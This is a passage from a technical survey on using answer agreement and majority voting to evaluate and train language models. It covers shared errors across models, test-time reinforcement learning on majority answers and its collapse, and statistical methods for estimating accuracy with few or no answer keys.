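Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 70B. This figure is lower partly because its denominator includes all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, even those on questions that Llama answered correctly, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly half of Ding's questions, so by Tan's measure Haiku shared about 40% of its errors with GPT-4.1. The remaining gap could arise because Tan and colleagues used trivia and school science questions and compared Qwen with a much larger model.

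The cross-model probe combines the first model's internal activations with those of a second model that processes the first model's answer. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. However, the probe needs labelled answers for training. When those came from a different dataset, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the single-model probe.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also shared many errors in the financial study. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova counted 159 on which both were consistent and wrong. They expected about 45 shared errors if the models failed independently, which gives the paper's ratio of 3.5. But the 45 appears to include shared errors of any kind, and there were 282 of those, so the ratio would be about 6 if both counts covered the same errors.

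Part of this excess comes from some questions being harder than others. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models are each wrong on 20% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. If their errors are independent within each group, both models are wrong on 2% of all questions, twice the 1% expected from their overall error rates of 10%. The items also include up to ten versions of the same question, so one shared mistake can count several times. The result shows that a second model isn't an independent check, but it doesn't show that the two models have the same misconceptions.

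A majority vote may gain little from more models of the same family. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used several language models as judges to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. The judges fell into two groups. The GPT-6 models tended to blame earlier steps, while GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 blamed later ones and more often found no mistake. A majority label would therefore have depended on how many judges came from each group. The paper recommends measuring agreement between the groups, because agreement among all judges makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

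The majority answer also depends on how the models' votes are combined. Suppose one model gives W in all ten of its outputs, and two others each give X five times, Y three times and W twice. If all the outputs are pooled, W wins with 14 votes to 10 for X. If each model instead casts one vote for its most common answer, X wins 2 to 1. Pooling favours the model whose outputs agree most, which in Ding's data was not the most accurate model.

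### What agreement labels measure well

Agreement labels are right for questions about the model's behaviour rather than the truth. Oh and Lee used them properly to test whether LSC finds the majority answer, since that is what LSC is meant to do. A company can likewise use them to check whether customers who ask the same question get the same answer.

For this purpose, the chance that two outputs agree is often a better measure than C, which tends to be too high when K is small. If a model guesses evenly among four options, its most likely answer has a probability of 0.25, but C averages 0.625 at K = 2 because it can only be 0.5 or 1. Althoubi's collision formula gives the share of pairs that agree when applied to all K outputs instead of only the wrong ones. This share has the same expected value for every K ≥ 2. For votes of 6, 3 and 1, it is (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.4.

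Repeating one prompt measures stability only for that prompt. Bartsch and colleagues asked models to continue a number sequence and, in a separate conversation, to give the rule behind it. GPT-4's two answers were consistent 82% of the time on average, compared with 67% for text-davinci-003. Checking this kind of consistency also requires no key, since a program can test whether the rule produces the continuation.

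Agreement can also show when further sampling is pointless. With a budget of K outputs, suppose that after n of them the leading answer has v₁ votes and the next has v₂. If

v₁ − v₂ > K − n,

the remaining outputs can't change the winner, so stopping is completely safe. With K = 50, this takes at least 26 outputs even when all of them agree. Ding's stopping rule saved 60% of the outputs without raising the error rate, so it must often have stopped before the result was certain. For GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought, it saved 82% and used about nine outputs per question.

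Stopping this early is reasonable because a few identical outputs are strong evidence of the model's most likely answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and, before sampling, the model's probability of giving the first is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After n identical outputs, the probability that the repeated answer is the model's more likely one is 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹, which is 97% after four outputs and 99.8% after eight. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the rule also stops early on self-consistent errors.

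## Training a model on its own majority answer

Developers can also use agreement labels to train a model. In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths questions, a program compares each output with the answer key, gives it a reward of 1 or 0, and adjusts the model's weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with the model's own majority answer. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), needs only the questions, so a developer can train a model on a test's questions before testing it on them.

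### How the method works

For each question, the program repeats four steps:

1. It samples 64 outputs from the current model and extracts their answers.
2. It takes the most frequent answer as a provisional key.
3. It keeps 32 of the outputs and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the provisional key and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It updates the weights and returns to step 1 with the updated model.

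Each output's reward is its agreement label. The update rule, GRPO, compares this reward with the average for the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question on which all outputs agree. The program takes a new vote each time, so the provisional key can change during training.

Zuo and colleagues trained their models on each test separately and then measured sample accuracy A on the same questions, using 16 outputs per question. The table shows the average A, in percent, before and after training for four of their six main models.

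| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in maths are large, but the six models' scores on GPQA changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points. Most of these models started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their majority answers were unreliable training labels.

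Part of the gain on MATH-500 probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 25.9% of the easiest questions and 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have been its main problem. Its outputs on the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. When Zuo and colleagues trained it on those questions alone, the average fell to 624 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.2%. The two models in the table that already followed instructions, Llama and Qwen3, gained much less on MATH-500.

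The same study also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the real answer key. Majority rewards raised accuracy almost as much as the answer key did, even though training on a test's own answers should give about the best score this kind of training can reach.

### Right rewards from a wrong majority

Zuo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy during training. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions on which the provisional key is right, which is the average of M. *Reward accuracy* is the share of outputs that get the same reward under the provisional key as under the real one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, label accuracy started at 37%, but reward accuracy was 92%.

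Suppose that six of 64 outputs give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer and the other 56 give various other wrong answers. The most common answer becomes the provisional key, so the six wrong outputs get a reward of 1 and the two right ones get 0. Those eight rewards are incorrect. The other 56 outputs correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 87.5% even though the provisional key is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

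The example is close to what happened on AIME. If every reward is correct when the majority is right, and a share x of rewards is correct when the majority is wrong, then 0.37 + 0.63x = 0.92, so x is about 0.87. That share equals 1 − C − A, so the majority answer and the right answer together made up only about 13% of the outputs on questions where the majority was wrong.

However, reward accuracy makes the training signal look better than it is. The model's A on AIME was 12.9% before training, so giving every output a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time without teaching the model anything. In the example, the average reward is 6/64, or 0.09. Only the six outputs with the repeated wrong answer are above this average, so the update makes that answer more likely and makes the two right outputs less likely, along with the scattered wrong ones. The 56 correct rewards don't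 change this, but they do limit the harm at first because no single wrong answer is common yet.

### Which voting errors more samples remove

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two reasons why the provisional key can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be incorrect (*population-majority bias*), or the sampled majority may differ from the most likely answer by chance (*finite-rollout variation*). Let B be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the vote misses the most likely answer. With two possible answers, the probability of a wrong provisional key is

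B + (1 − 2B)V.

This is V when the most likely answer is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. The paper proves that V is at most exp(−2K(p − ½)²), where p is the probability of a right output, so V falls towards zero as K grows.

Drawing more samples reduces only the chance variation in the majority answer. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, a small vote sometimes produces a correct answer key by luck, and a larger vote makes this less likely.

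The paper compared 16, 32 and 64 outputs per question with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC. With more outputs, the accuracy of the provisional keys fluctuated less and test accuracy rose more steadily. A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether B is 0 or 1, and so can't tell which questions will get worse.

### Sharpening towards the most frequent answer

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, prove what majority rewards do to a single question. They assume that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one. The best solution multiplies each output's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since r is 1 for outputs with the majority answer and 0 for all others, the probability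 p of the majority answer becomes

p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by exp(1/β). The answer key does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.6. Each full update triples that answer's odds (β ≈ 0.91). With many samples, C is close to the majority answer's probability.

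| Updates | C | A if the majority is right | A if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

C rises in the same way in both cases. On a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of question, average C would rise from 0.60 to 0.98 while average A and average M stayed at 0.5. The calibration error of C against M would therefore grow from 0.10 to 0.48.

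Sharpening also makes C less useful for telling right majorities from wrong ones. Suppose the majority answer is right on one question, with probability 0.8, and wrong on another, with probability 0.6. Three updates raise these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.98. Ten outputs would then be unanimous 91% of the time on the first question and 78% on the second, up from 11% and 0.6% before training.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan see sharpening as useful because it reduces the number of samples needed to identify the model's most likely answer. By their approximation, a developer who wants to be 90% sure of that answer needs about 115 samples in the two-answer example before training and about 11 after one update. The saving was smaller in practice. With a related reward that favours a wide gap between the two most common answers, the average number of samples on MATH-500 fell from 86.5 to 61.2 for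 Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The samples only identify the model's most likely answer, which may still be wrong.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to repeated updates. In practice, each update moves the model only part of the way to the best solution. The paper proves that the probability of the first majority answer still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely.

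### Why accuracy can exceed the first vote

If the majority answer never changed, training could raise average A no higher than the untrained model's average M. In practice, training has raised it well above that limit. On MATH-500, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the majority answer among 100 outputs from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 36.6% of the time, while single outputs were right 71.9% of the time after TTRL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 62.2% and 83.6%. The majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on many questions.

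The proofs treat each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns on one question can change its answers to others. It may learn a method of solution or simply how to present a final answer. Training can also make it fail questions it used to get right. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up failing about 10% of the MATH-500 questions that its first majority had got right, though it also solved some new ones.

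He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one question at a time. The reward came from the model's token probabilities, not from a vote, but it also favours answers the model already prefers. On 22 of 25 questions, training only strengthened the initial answer, whether right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one.

They then trained the model separately on six questions for which the most rewarded output was mostly wrong. Two questions outside this set still changed from wrong to right. The same two had changed when the model trained on them directly, so it probably already leaned towards their right answers. The experiment is some evidence of transfer between questions, but it doesn't show how often such transfer helps on questions nobody picked in advance.

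### When the rewards rise and accuracy falls

He and colleagues also compared majority rewards with key rewards over a longer period. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first the model trained on majority answers did as well as or better than the one trained on the key. Later its majority reward kept rising while its reward accuracy and test scores fell. Changing the training settings only delayed this collapse. With the most stable combination of settings, it came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

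Majority rewards allow this kind of failure because they don't require the answer to relate to the question. A model that answered "1" to every question would get the full majority reward every time, but almost no key reward.

In runs of 600 training steps each, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 questions but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to those few questions without changing its general behaviour much. The model diverged about twice as far from its starting point with 512 questions as with 32, which fits this explanation.

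One experiment used 32 questions on which the model's majority answer before training was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the provisional keys were still wrong on every question, and a larger share of the outputs matched them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 nevertheless went up, so a better score on other tests is poor evidence that the rewards were right. The model could have improved by learning the expected answer format, which is how He and colleagues explain the early gains from this kind of training.

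Even when the training set is small, the model's accuracy on the training questions can fall. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. The provisional keys were almost always wrong, C rose to nearly 1, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was far larger on the 1,351 maths questions of MMLU-Pro, where TTRL lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

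The starting model also matters, so a setup that works on one model may not work on another. In He and colleagues' experiments on DAPO-17k, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B was near zero by step 200, while that of a same-sized Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40.

### Weighting and filtering the majority answer

Many successors to TTRL try to make the provisional key more reliable, but according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most still depend on how often each answer occurs. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes PC-Dr.DPO, which uses C to make smaller updates on questions where the vote is less stable.

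The method trains on pairs of outputs, one with the provisional answer and one without. It weights the pairs for each question in proportion to ν^(1/(2C)), where ν is the probability that the current model assigns to preferring the output with the provisional answer. When C is low, more of the weight goes to pairs where the model already prefers that output, and these pairs require little change to the model.

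Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.5. Lowering C from 1 to 0.25 changes their weights from 0.56 and 0.44 to 0.72 and 0.28. The upper limit on the update's size is proportional to the weighted average of 1 − ν, which falls from 0.33 to 0.28. The correction is fairly mild, and a large wrong majority still gets nearly the full update.

The paper compares PC-Dr.DPO with TTRL and two other methods on five models and six tests. The table shows percent accuracy on two of the tests.

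| | AMC: untrained | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO | MMLU-Pro maths: untrained | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 72.4 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 46.8 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5 | 29.9 | 34.6 | 43.5 | Collapsed | 45.8 |

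PC-Dr.DPO's clearest advantage is that it avoided the large losses on MMLU-Pro. The paper reports that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 cases. Four of those were ties and in two others every method collapsed, so it beat the best competing method in 18.

Weighting by C explains only part of the result. PC-Dr.DPO also chooses its provisional answer differently, by scoring each candidate answer on how much the previous update raised the probability of each output that gave it, added up over those outputs. For Qwen2.5-3B on AMC, accuracy was 45.8% with both features, 42.0% without the weighting by C and 44.6% with an ordinary majority vote.

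*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) filters majority answers, rewarding one only if the vote meets strict consensus criteria. It also uses negative labels to steer the model away from some answers. A strict threshold removes narrow majorities, many of which would change if the model were sampled again. But it keeps wrong answers that win by a large majority, such as those GPT-4.1 gives on GPQA.

Questions with several right answers remain a problem even with weighting or filtering by agreement. In the headache example, majority rewards would teach the model to name ibuprofen every time, although acetaminophen is also correct. For such questions, *MS-TTRL* tries to preserve a variety of answers while estimating which are right.

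### Training a model to state its own agreement

A developer can also use agreement to train the model's stated confidence rather than its answers. In this approach, known as self-calibration, the developer samples many outputs during training and teaches the model to state C as its confidence. The model can then estimate C in a single output, without a vote on each new question.

The target has to match the answer the model is rating. In the ten-vote example, six outputs give W, three give X and one gives Y. If the model is trained to state C, which is 0.6 here, for all ten outputs, it will state a confidence of 0.6 in X, although it gives that answer only 30% of the time. Using each answer's own share of the votes as its target avoids this, with targets of 0.6 for W, 0.3 for X and 0.1 for Y. However, if the right answer is X, the model still learns to be twice as confident in W as in X.

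Self-calibration could greatly improve a model that nearly always states high confidence but varies its answers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was far too confident on the factual questions with one right answer, although its agreement was close to its accuracy. Learning to state its agreement would remove most of that overconfidence. GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA was far above its accuracy, so even perfect training on C would leave it overconfident by about 41 points. A model can learn from C how stable its answers are, but not which of the stable answers are false.

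Training the stated confidence after TTRL would make this worse, because TTRL raises C whether the majority answer is right or wrong. A developer who wants to use both should at least check that C still predicts correctness after TTRL.

### Checking accuracy against an independent key

A developer without an answer key can track the majority reward and C during training but can't detect a collapse from them, because both rise whether the model becomes more accurate or settles on wrong answers. In He and colleagues' long runs, a developer who chose the version of the model with the highest majority reward would have chosen one that had already collapsed.

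He and colleagues propose a test called the Model Collapse Step, the number of training steps before reward accuracy falls below 1%. Among seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on an answer key, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. A developer needs an answer key to compute the Model Collapse Step as they define it, because reward accuracy compares rewards based on the majority answer with rewards based on the key, although they state that the test needs no key.

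Scoring a TTRL model on its training questions is legitimate if the answer key had no part in the training, and the score measures how well the model now does on those questions. But a developer who tries several settings and keeps the one with the best score has used the key to choose the model. Zuo and colleagues found that two such settings, the sampling temperature and the number of passes through the data, could decide whether training succeeded. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reduces this use of the key by fixing the length of training for each test and reporting the final version, even if an earlier one was better.

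The developer needs a separate set of questions with its own key to find out whether the improvement carries over to new questions. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test at a time and found that its accuracy also rose on the others. But He and colleagues got gains on other tests even from provisional keys that were nearly all wrong, so the developer should also score the training questions to see how many wrong answers the model has learned to repeat.

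## Estimating accuracy from few or no reliable answers

Experts may have time to check a few hundred answers but not several thousand, and on some questions nobody knows the right answer. In either case, an evaluator can't compute A or M for the whole test but can try to estimate the average. The table lists four ways to do this, which differ most in whether they can detect a wrong answer that the model repeats in every output.

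| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption | Can it detect repeated errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small audit combined with C | Expert answers to a random sample of questions | The experts are right and the sample is random | Yes, in the average score |
| Disagreement between outputs | None | The model is calibrated | No |
| Inference from several raters | Answers from other models or people | Raters make mistakes independently | Only errors the other raters don't share |
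| "Surprisingly popular" voting | Each rater's prediction of the others' answers | Some raters know the right answer and expect most others to miss it | Sometimes |

### A small audit and many unaudited questions

Suppose a model has answered 2,200 questions, and experts work out the right answers to 200 of them, chosen at random. The evaluator knows C for every question but M only for the 200. On those, C averages 0.78 and M averages 0.62, so agreement exceeds accuracy by 0.16. On the other 2,000 questions, C averages 0.80. Subtracting the same excess gives an estimated majority accuracy of 0.64:

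estimate = mean C (unaudited) + mean of M − C (audited) = 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.78) = 0.64.

This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). It combines a few trusted labels with many easily obtained predictions, and here the prediction is C. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau et al., 2024) applies PPI to model evaluation, with labels written by an AI system as the predictions. The method uses a small set of human labels to measure the bias of the AI labels, then removes that bias from the score.

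C doesn't have to be calibrated. If C were 0.1 higher on every question, both of its averages would rise by 0.1 and the estimate would stay at 0.64. The estimate also accounts for errors that every output repeats, because the experts find them in the sample. But it covers only average accuracy, so it doesn't identify which of the 2,000 unaudited majority answers are wrong.

The two averages come from different questions, so their variances add. If C has a variance of 0.04 and M − C has a variance of 0.20, the standard error is √(0.04/2,000 + 0.20/200), or about 0.032. The audit alone gives an estimate of 0.62 with a standard error of √(0.236/200), or about 0.034. The 2,000 unaudited questions therefore add about as much precision as 31 more audited ones.

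The gain is small because C is only weakly linked to M. Subtracting C from M reduces the variance only from 0.236 to 0.20. The remaining variance is divided by the number of audited questions, 200, so even a million unaudited questions would leave the standard error at about 0.032.

These variances imply an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.39 between C and M. With unlimited unaudited questions and the best use of C, the standard error is √(1 − correlation²) times that of the audit alone, a reduction of 8% here. Ding's correlations between C and M range from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME. These are rank correlations, but as a rough guide, using C with an audit of 200 questions would give at most the precision of auditing 208 questions in the first case and 307 in the second.

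If the link is weaker still, adding C can make the estimate worse. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard error in the example would be 0.036, higher than for the audit alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) solved this problem in *PPI++* by adding a factor λ that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = mean M (audited) + λ · (mean C (unaudited) − mean C (audited)).

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores C. For an average, the best λ is cov(C, M) / [var(C) · (1 + n/N)], where n is the number of audited questions and N is the number of unaudited ones. In the example, the best λ is 0.86, so the estimate barely changes. At a correlation of 0.1, λ falls to 0.22 and the standard error returns to 0.034. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the data, and the method's guarantees apply to large samples.

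### Better predictions than C

Several signals combined can predict M better than C does. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, a seven-signal predictor had a Brier score of 0.147 on 100 questions, compared with 0.236 for giving every question the same probability. Majority accuracy in that test was 62%, as in the example. An error variance of 0.147 instead of 0.20 would lower the standard error to about 0.028, equivalent to auditing about 300 questions. However, the author designed this analysis after seeing the results, and the test used a small model on grade-school maths. An evaluator who fits such a predictor to the audited questions should predict each of them using a version fitted to the others, as that paper did. Otherwise the predictor will look more accurate on the audited questions than it is on the rest.

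A doubtful answer key is likely to be a much better predictor than C. If a key gives the wrong value of M on one question in ten, at random, its labels have a correlation of 0.79 with the true M. Combining these labels with the same audit of 200 questions lowers the standard error to about 0.022, which is equivalent to auditing about 460 questions. The evaluator can therefore use a faulty key without correcting all of it, as long as experts check a random sample.

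An automatic grader can agree with people often and still add little to an estimate based on human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot responses people had preferred, in comparisons covering 70 models. It matched the human choice 68.3% of the time, but the correlation between its predictions and the human choices was only 0.18. Two raters who each picked the first response 80% of the time, at random, would match 68% of the time by chance. At a correlation of 0.18, even unlimited GPT-5.2 labels would improve the estimate only about as much as collecting 3% more human labels.

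*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method for testing whether a model meets a set standard when the automatic grader may be poor. The method adjusts the weight of the automatic labels as evidence about their quality comes in, and uses only the human labels if the grader is too inaccurate. When the evaluator tolerates only a very small chance of wrongly approving a model, the method provably needs no more human labels on average than a test that uses only human labels.

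According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that the choice of questions to audit doesn't depend on earlier results. An evaluator breaks this assumption by reading the first 50 expert labels and then assigning the experts to topics where the model did badly. This evaluator needs one of the newer versions of PPI that allow earlier results to guide which questions are audited.

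### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Without any audit, the evaluator can still measure how often two outputs for the same question disagree. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues proposed estimating error from this disagreement rate. This works if the model is calibrated for all of its answers, not just the most likely one.

Suppose a calibrated model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It produces the first answer 60% of the time, and on questions like this one, that answer is right 60% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so its expected accuracy is

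0.6 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.46.

The chance that two outputs agree is exactly the same sum, because both have to give the first answer, or both the second, or both the third. Averaged over a test, the share of agreeing pairs therefore equals the expected sample accuracy A. (Majority accuracy is higher: on questions like this one, the most likely answer is right 60% of the time.)

The equality fails for an overconfident model, whose outputs agree more often than they are right. GPT-4.1's average C on GPQA was 0.89, so at least 79% of pairs of outputs for the same question agreed. If the model were calibrated, its average A would also be at least 0.79. But its majority was right on only 48% of the entries, and A can exceed M by at most 1 − C on any question. Its average A was therefore at most 0.59, and the estimate would have been at least 20 points too high.

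Training on majority answers would make the estimate worse. In the earlier example with two answers and an equal number of right and wrong majorities, three updates raise the share of agreeing pairs from 0.52 to about 0.95, while A stays at 0.50.

With two possible answers, agreement can't distinguish a good model from a terrible one. If a model is right 90% of the time on every question, 82% of pairs agree, and the same is true if it is right 10% of the time. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reported a result close to the second case. Single outputs from GPT-OSS-120B were right 11.7% of the time on 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If all of the outputs were readable, at least 79% of pairs agreed, so the disagreement method would have estimated an accuracy of at least 79%. The low score could come partly from how the exam's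 makers selected the questions, or from faulty keys like those in its physics part, but the evaluator couldn't have noticed either from the outputs.

Low agreement is more informative, because A can't exceed C on questions with one right answer, even if the model isn't calibrated. GPT-4.1's C averaged 0.46 on AIME, so an evaluator could have concluded without an answer key that its single outputs were right at most 46% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to M.

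### Inferring the right answers from several raters

Dawid and Skene proposed a model in 1979 for cases where several raters answer the same questions and nobody knows the right answers. The model gives each rater separate error rates and assumes that, for a given right answer, the raters make mistakes independently. A program searches for the error rates that best fit the raters' answers, then uses them to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

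Three raters and two possible answers are enough to show how this can work. Let x be a rater's accuracy, the same whichever answer is right, and let d = 2x − 1. Two independent raters agree with probability (1 + d₁d₂)/2. Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then:

1. The products are d₁d₂ = 0.48, d₁d₃ = 0.32 and d₂d₃ = 0.24.
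2. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64, so d₁ = 0.8 and the first rater's accuracy is 0.9.
3. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same rates of agreement, so the evaluator also has to assume that the raters are better than chance.

Repeated outputs from one model can't replace the three raters. Suppose a model always gives the right answer on 60% of questions and always gives the same wrong answer on the other 40%. Any three outputs then agree on every question, all three products are 1, and the method infers an accuracy of 100%. More outputs don't help, because a model that was right on every question would produce the same pattern of agreement. The outputs are independent given the model's probabilities for the question, but not given the right answer alone, because the model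 may prefer a wrong one.

Other models help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, three models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and share half of their errors, so any two agree 82% of the time. From this, the formula gives each model an accuracy of 90% instead of 80%, because the estimate leaves out the shared errors.

Some of this dependence is unrelated to shared facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance, even though the strings had no correct answers.

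### Weighting models by their estimated accuracy

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a method close to Dawid and Skene's. It estimates the accuracy of several models from how often each pair gives each combination of answers, then weights the models' votes. On four-option questions, a model with an accuracy of x gets a weight of ln(3x/(1 − x)). This is zero for a model that guesses at random, 1.5 at an accuracy of 0.6 and 3.3 at 0.9, so one model at 0.9 can outvote two at 0.6.

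The main comparison used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The task in UltraFeedback is to choose the better of two responses. MMLU tests academic knowledge with four options per question, and the task in ARMMAN is to predict whether a woman will drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Best single model |
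|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

The weighted vote beat the plain majority on all three, but on MMLU the best single model beat both. An evaluator without an answer key wouldn't know for certain which model was best. The weighted vote's improvement over the majority is only indirect evidence that the accuracy estimates are right, because a weighted vote can work well even if all the estimates are somewhat too high.

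Ai and colleagues also selected the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. The plain majority was right on 17.2% of these and the weighted vote on 24.8%. Weighting can produce the right answer when the more accurate models are in the minority, but the weighted vote was still wrong on about three quarters of these questions.

A plain majority vote is provably the best rule when all raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. This result has been applied to repeated outputs from one model, but their mistakes aren't independent. The proof therefore doesn't show that the majority answer among repeated outputs is likely to be right, or that a rule using information beyond the answers couldn't do better.

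If the raters' error rates are known from an earlier audit, the evaluator doesn't have to infer them from agreement. Suppose a model judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 70% of the answers on a new test, the estimated accuracy is (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 67%. But if it accepts 40% of wrong answers on the new test, the true accuracy is 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such rates in its estimation and has a version that lets them differ between kinds of output. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends Dawid and Skene's model to use the probabilities that several language models give to their answers and to account for how the answers are related in meaning.

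A panel of models can still be much better than repeated outputs from one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across models to choose among answers sampled from Qwen3-235B. On seven tests, this beat self-consistency by 0.5 to 20 points, with the largest gain on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. With answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, the gains were 20 points on AIME 2024, 6.6 on GPQA and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro. The paper also describes a floor of shared errors that agreement between the models can't remove.

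Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain from pooling five models, but they used yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and future events, where all wrong outputs necessarily agree. Their own data suggest that majority voting succeeds, at least on AIME, because wrong outputs often disagree. When the most common AIME answer was wrong, it made up only 20% to 63% of the wrong outputs, depending on the model. They instead argue that combining answers works in maths because a verifier can filter out wrong ones, but this can't explain the success of majority voting, which uses no verifier.

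### "Surprisingly popular" voting

The methods described so far accept a large majority's wrong answer unless an expert or a more accurate rater contradicts it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that can overturn such a majority without data on anyone's accuracy. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

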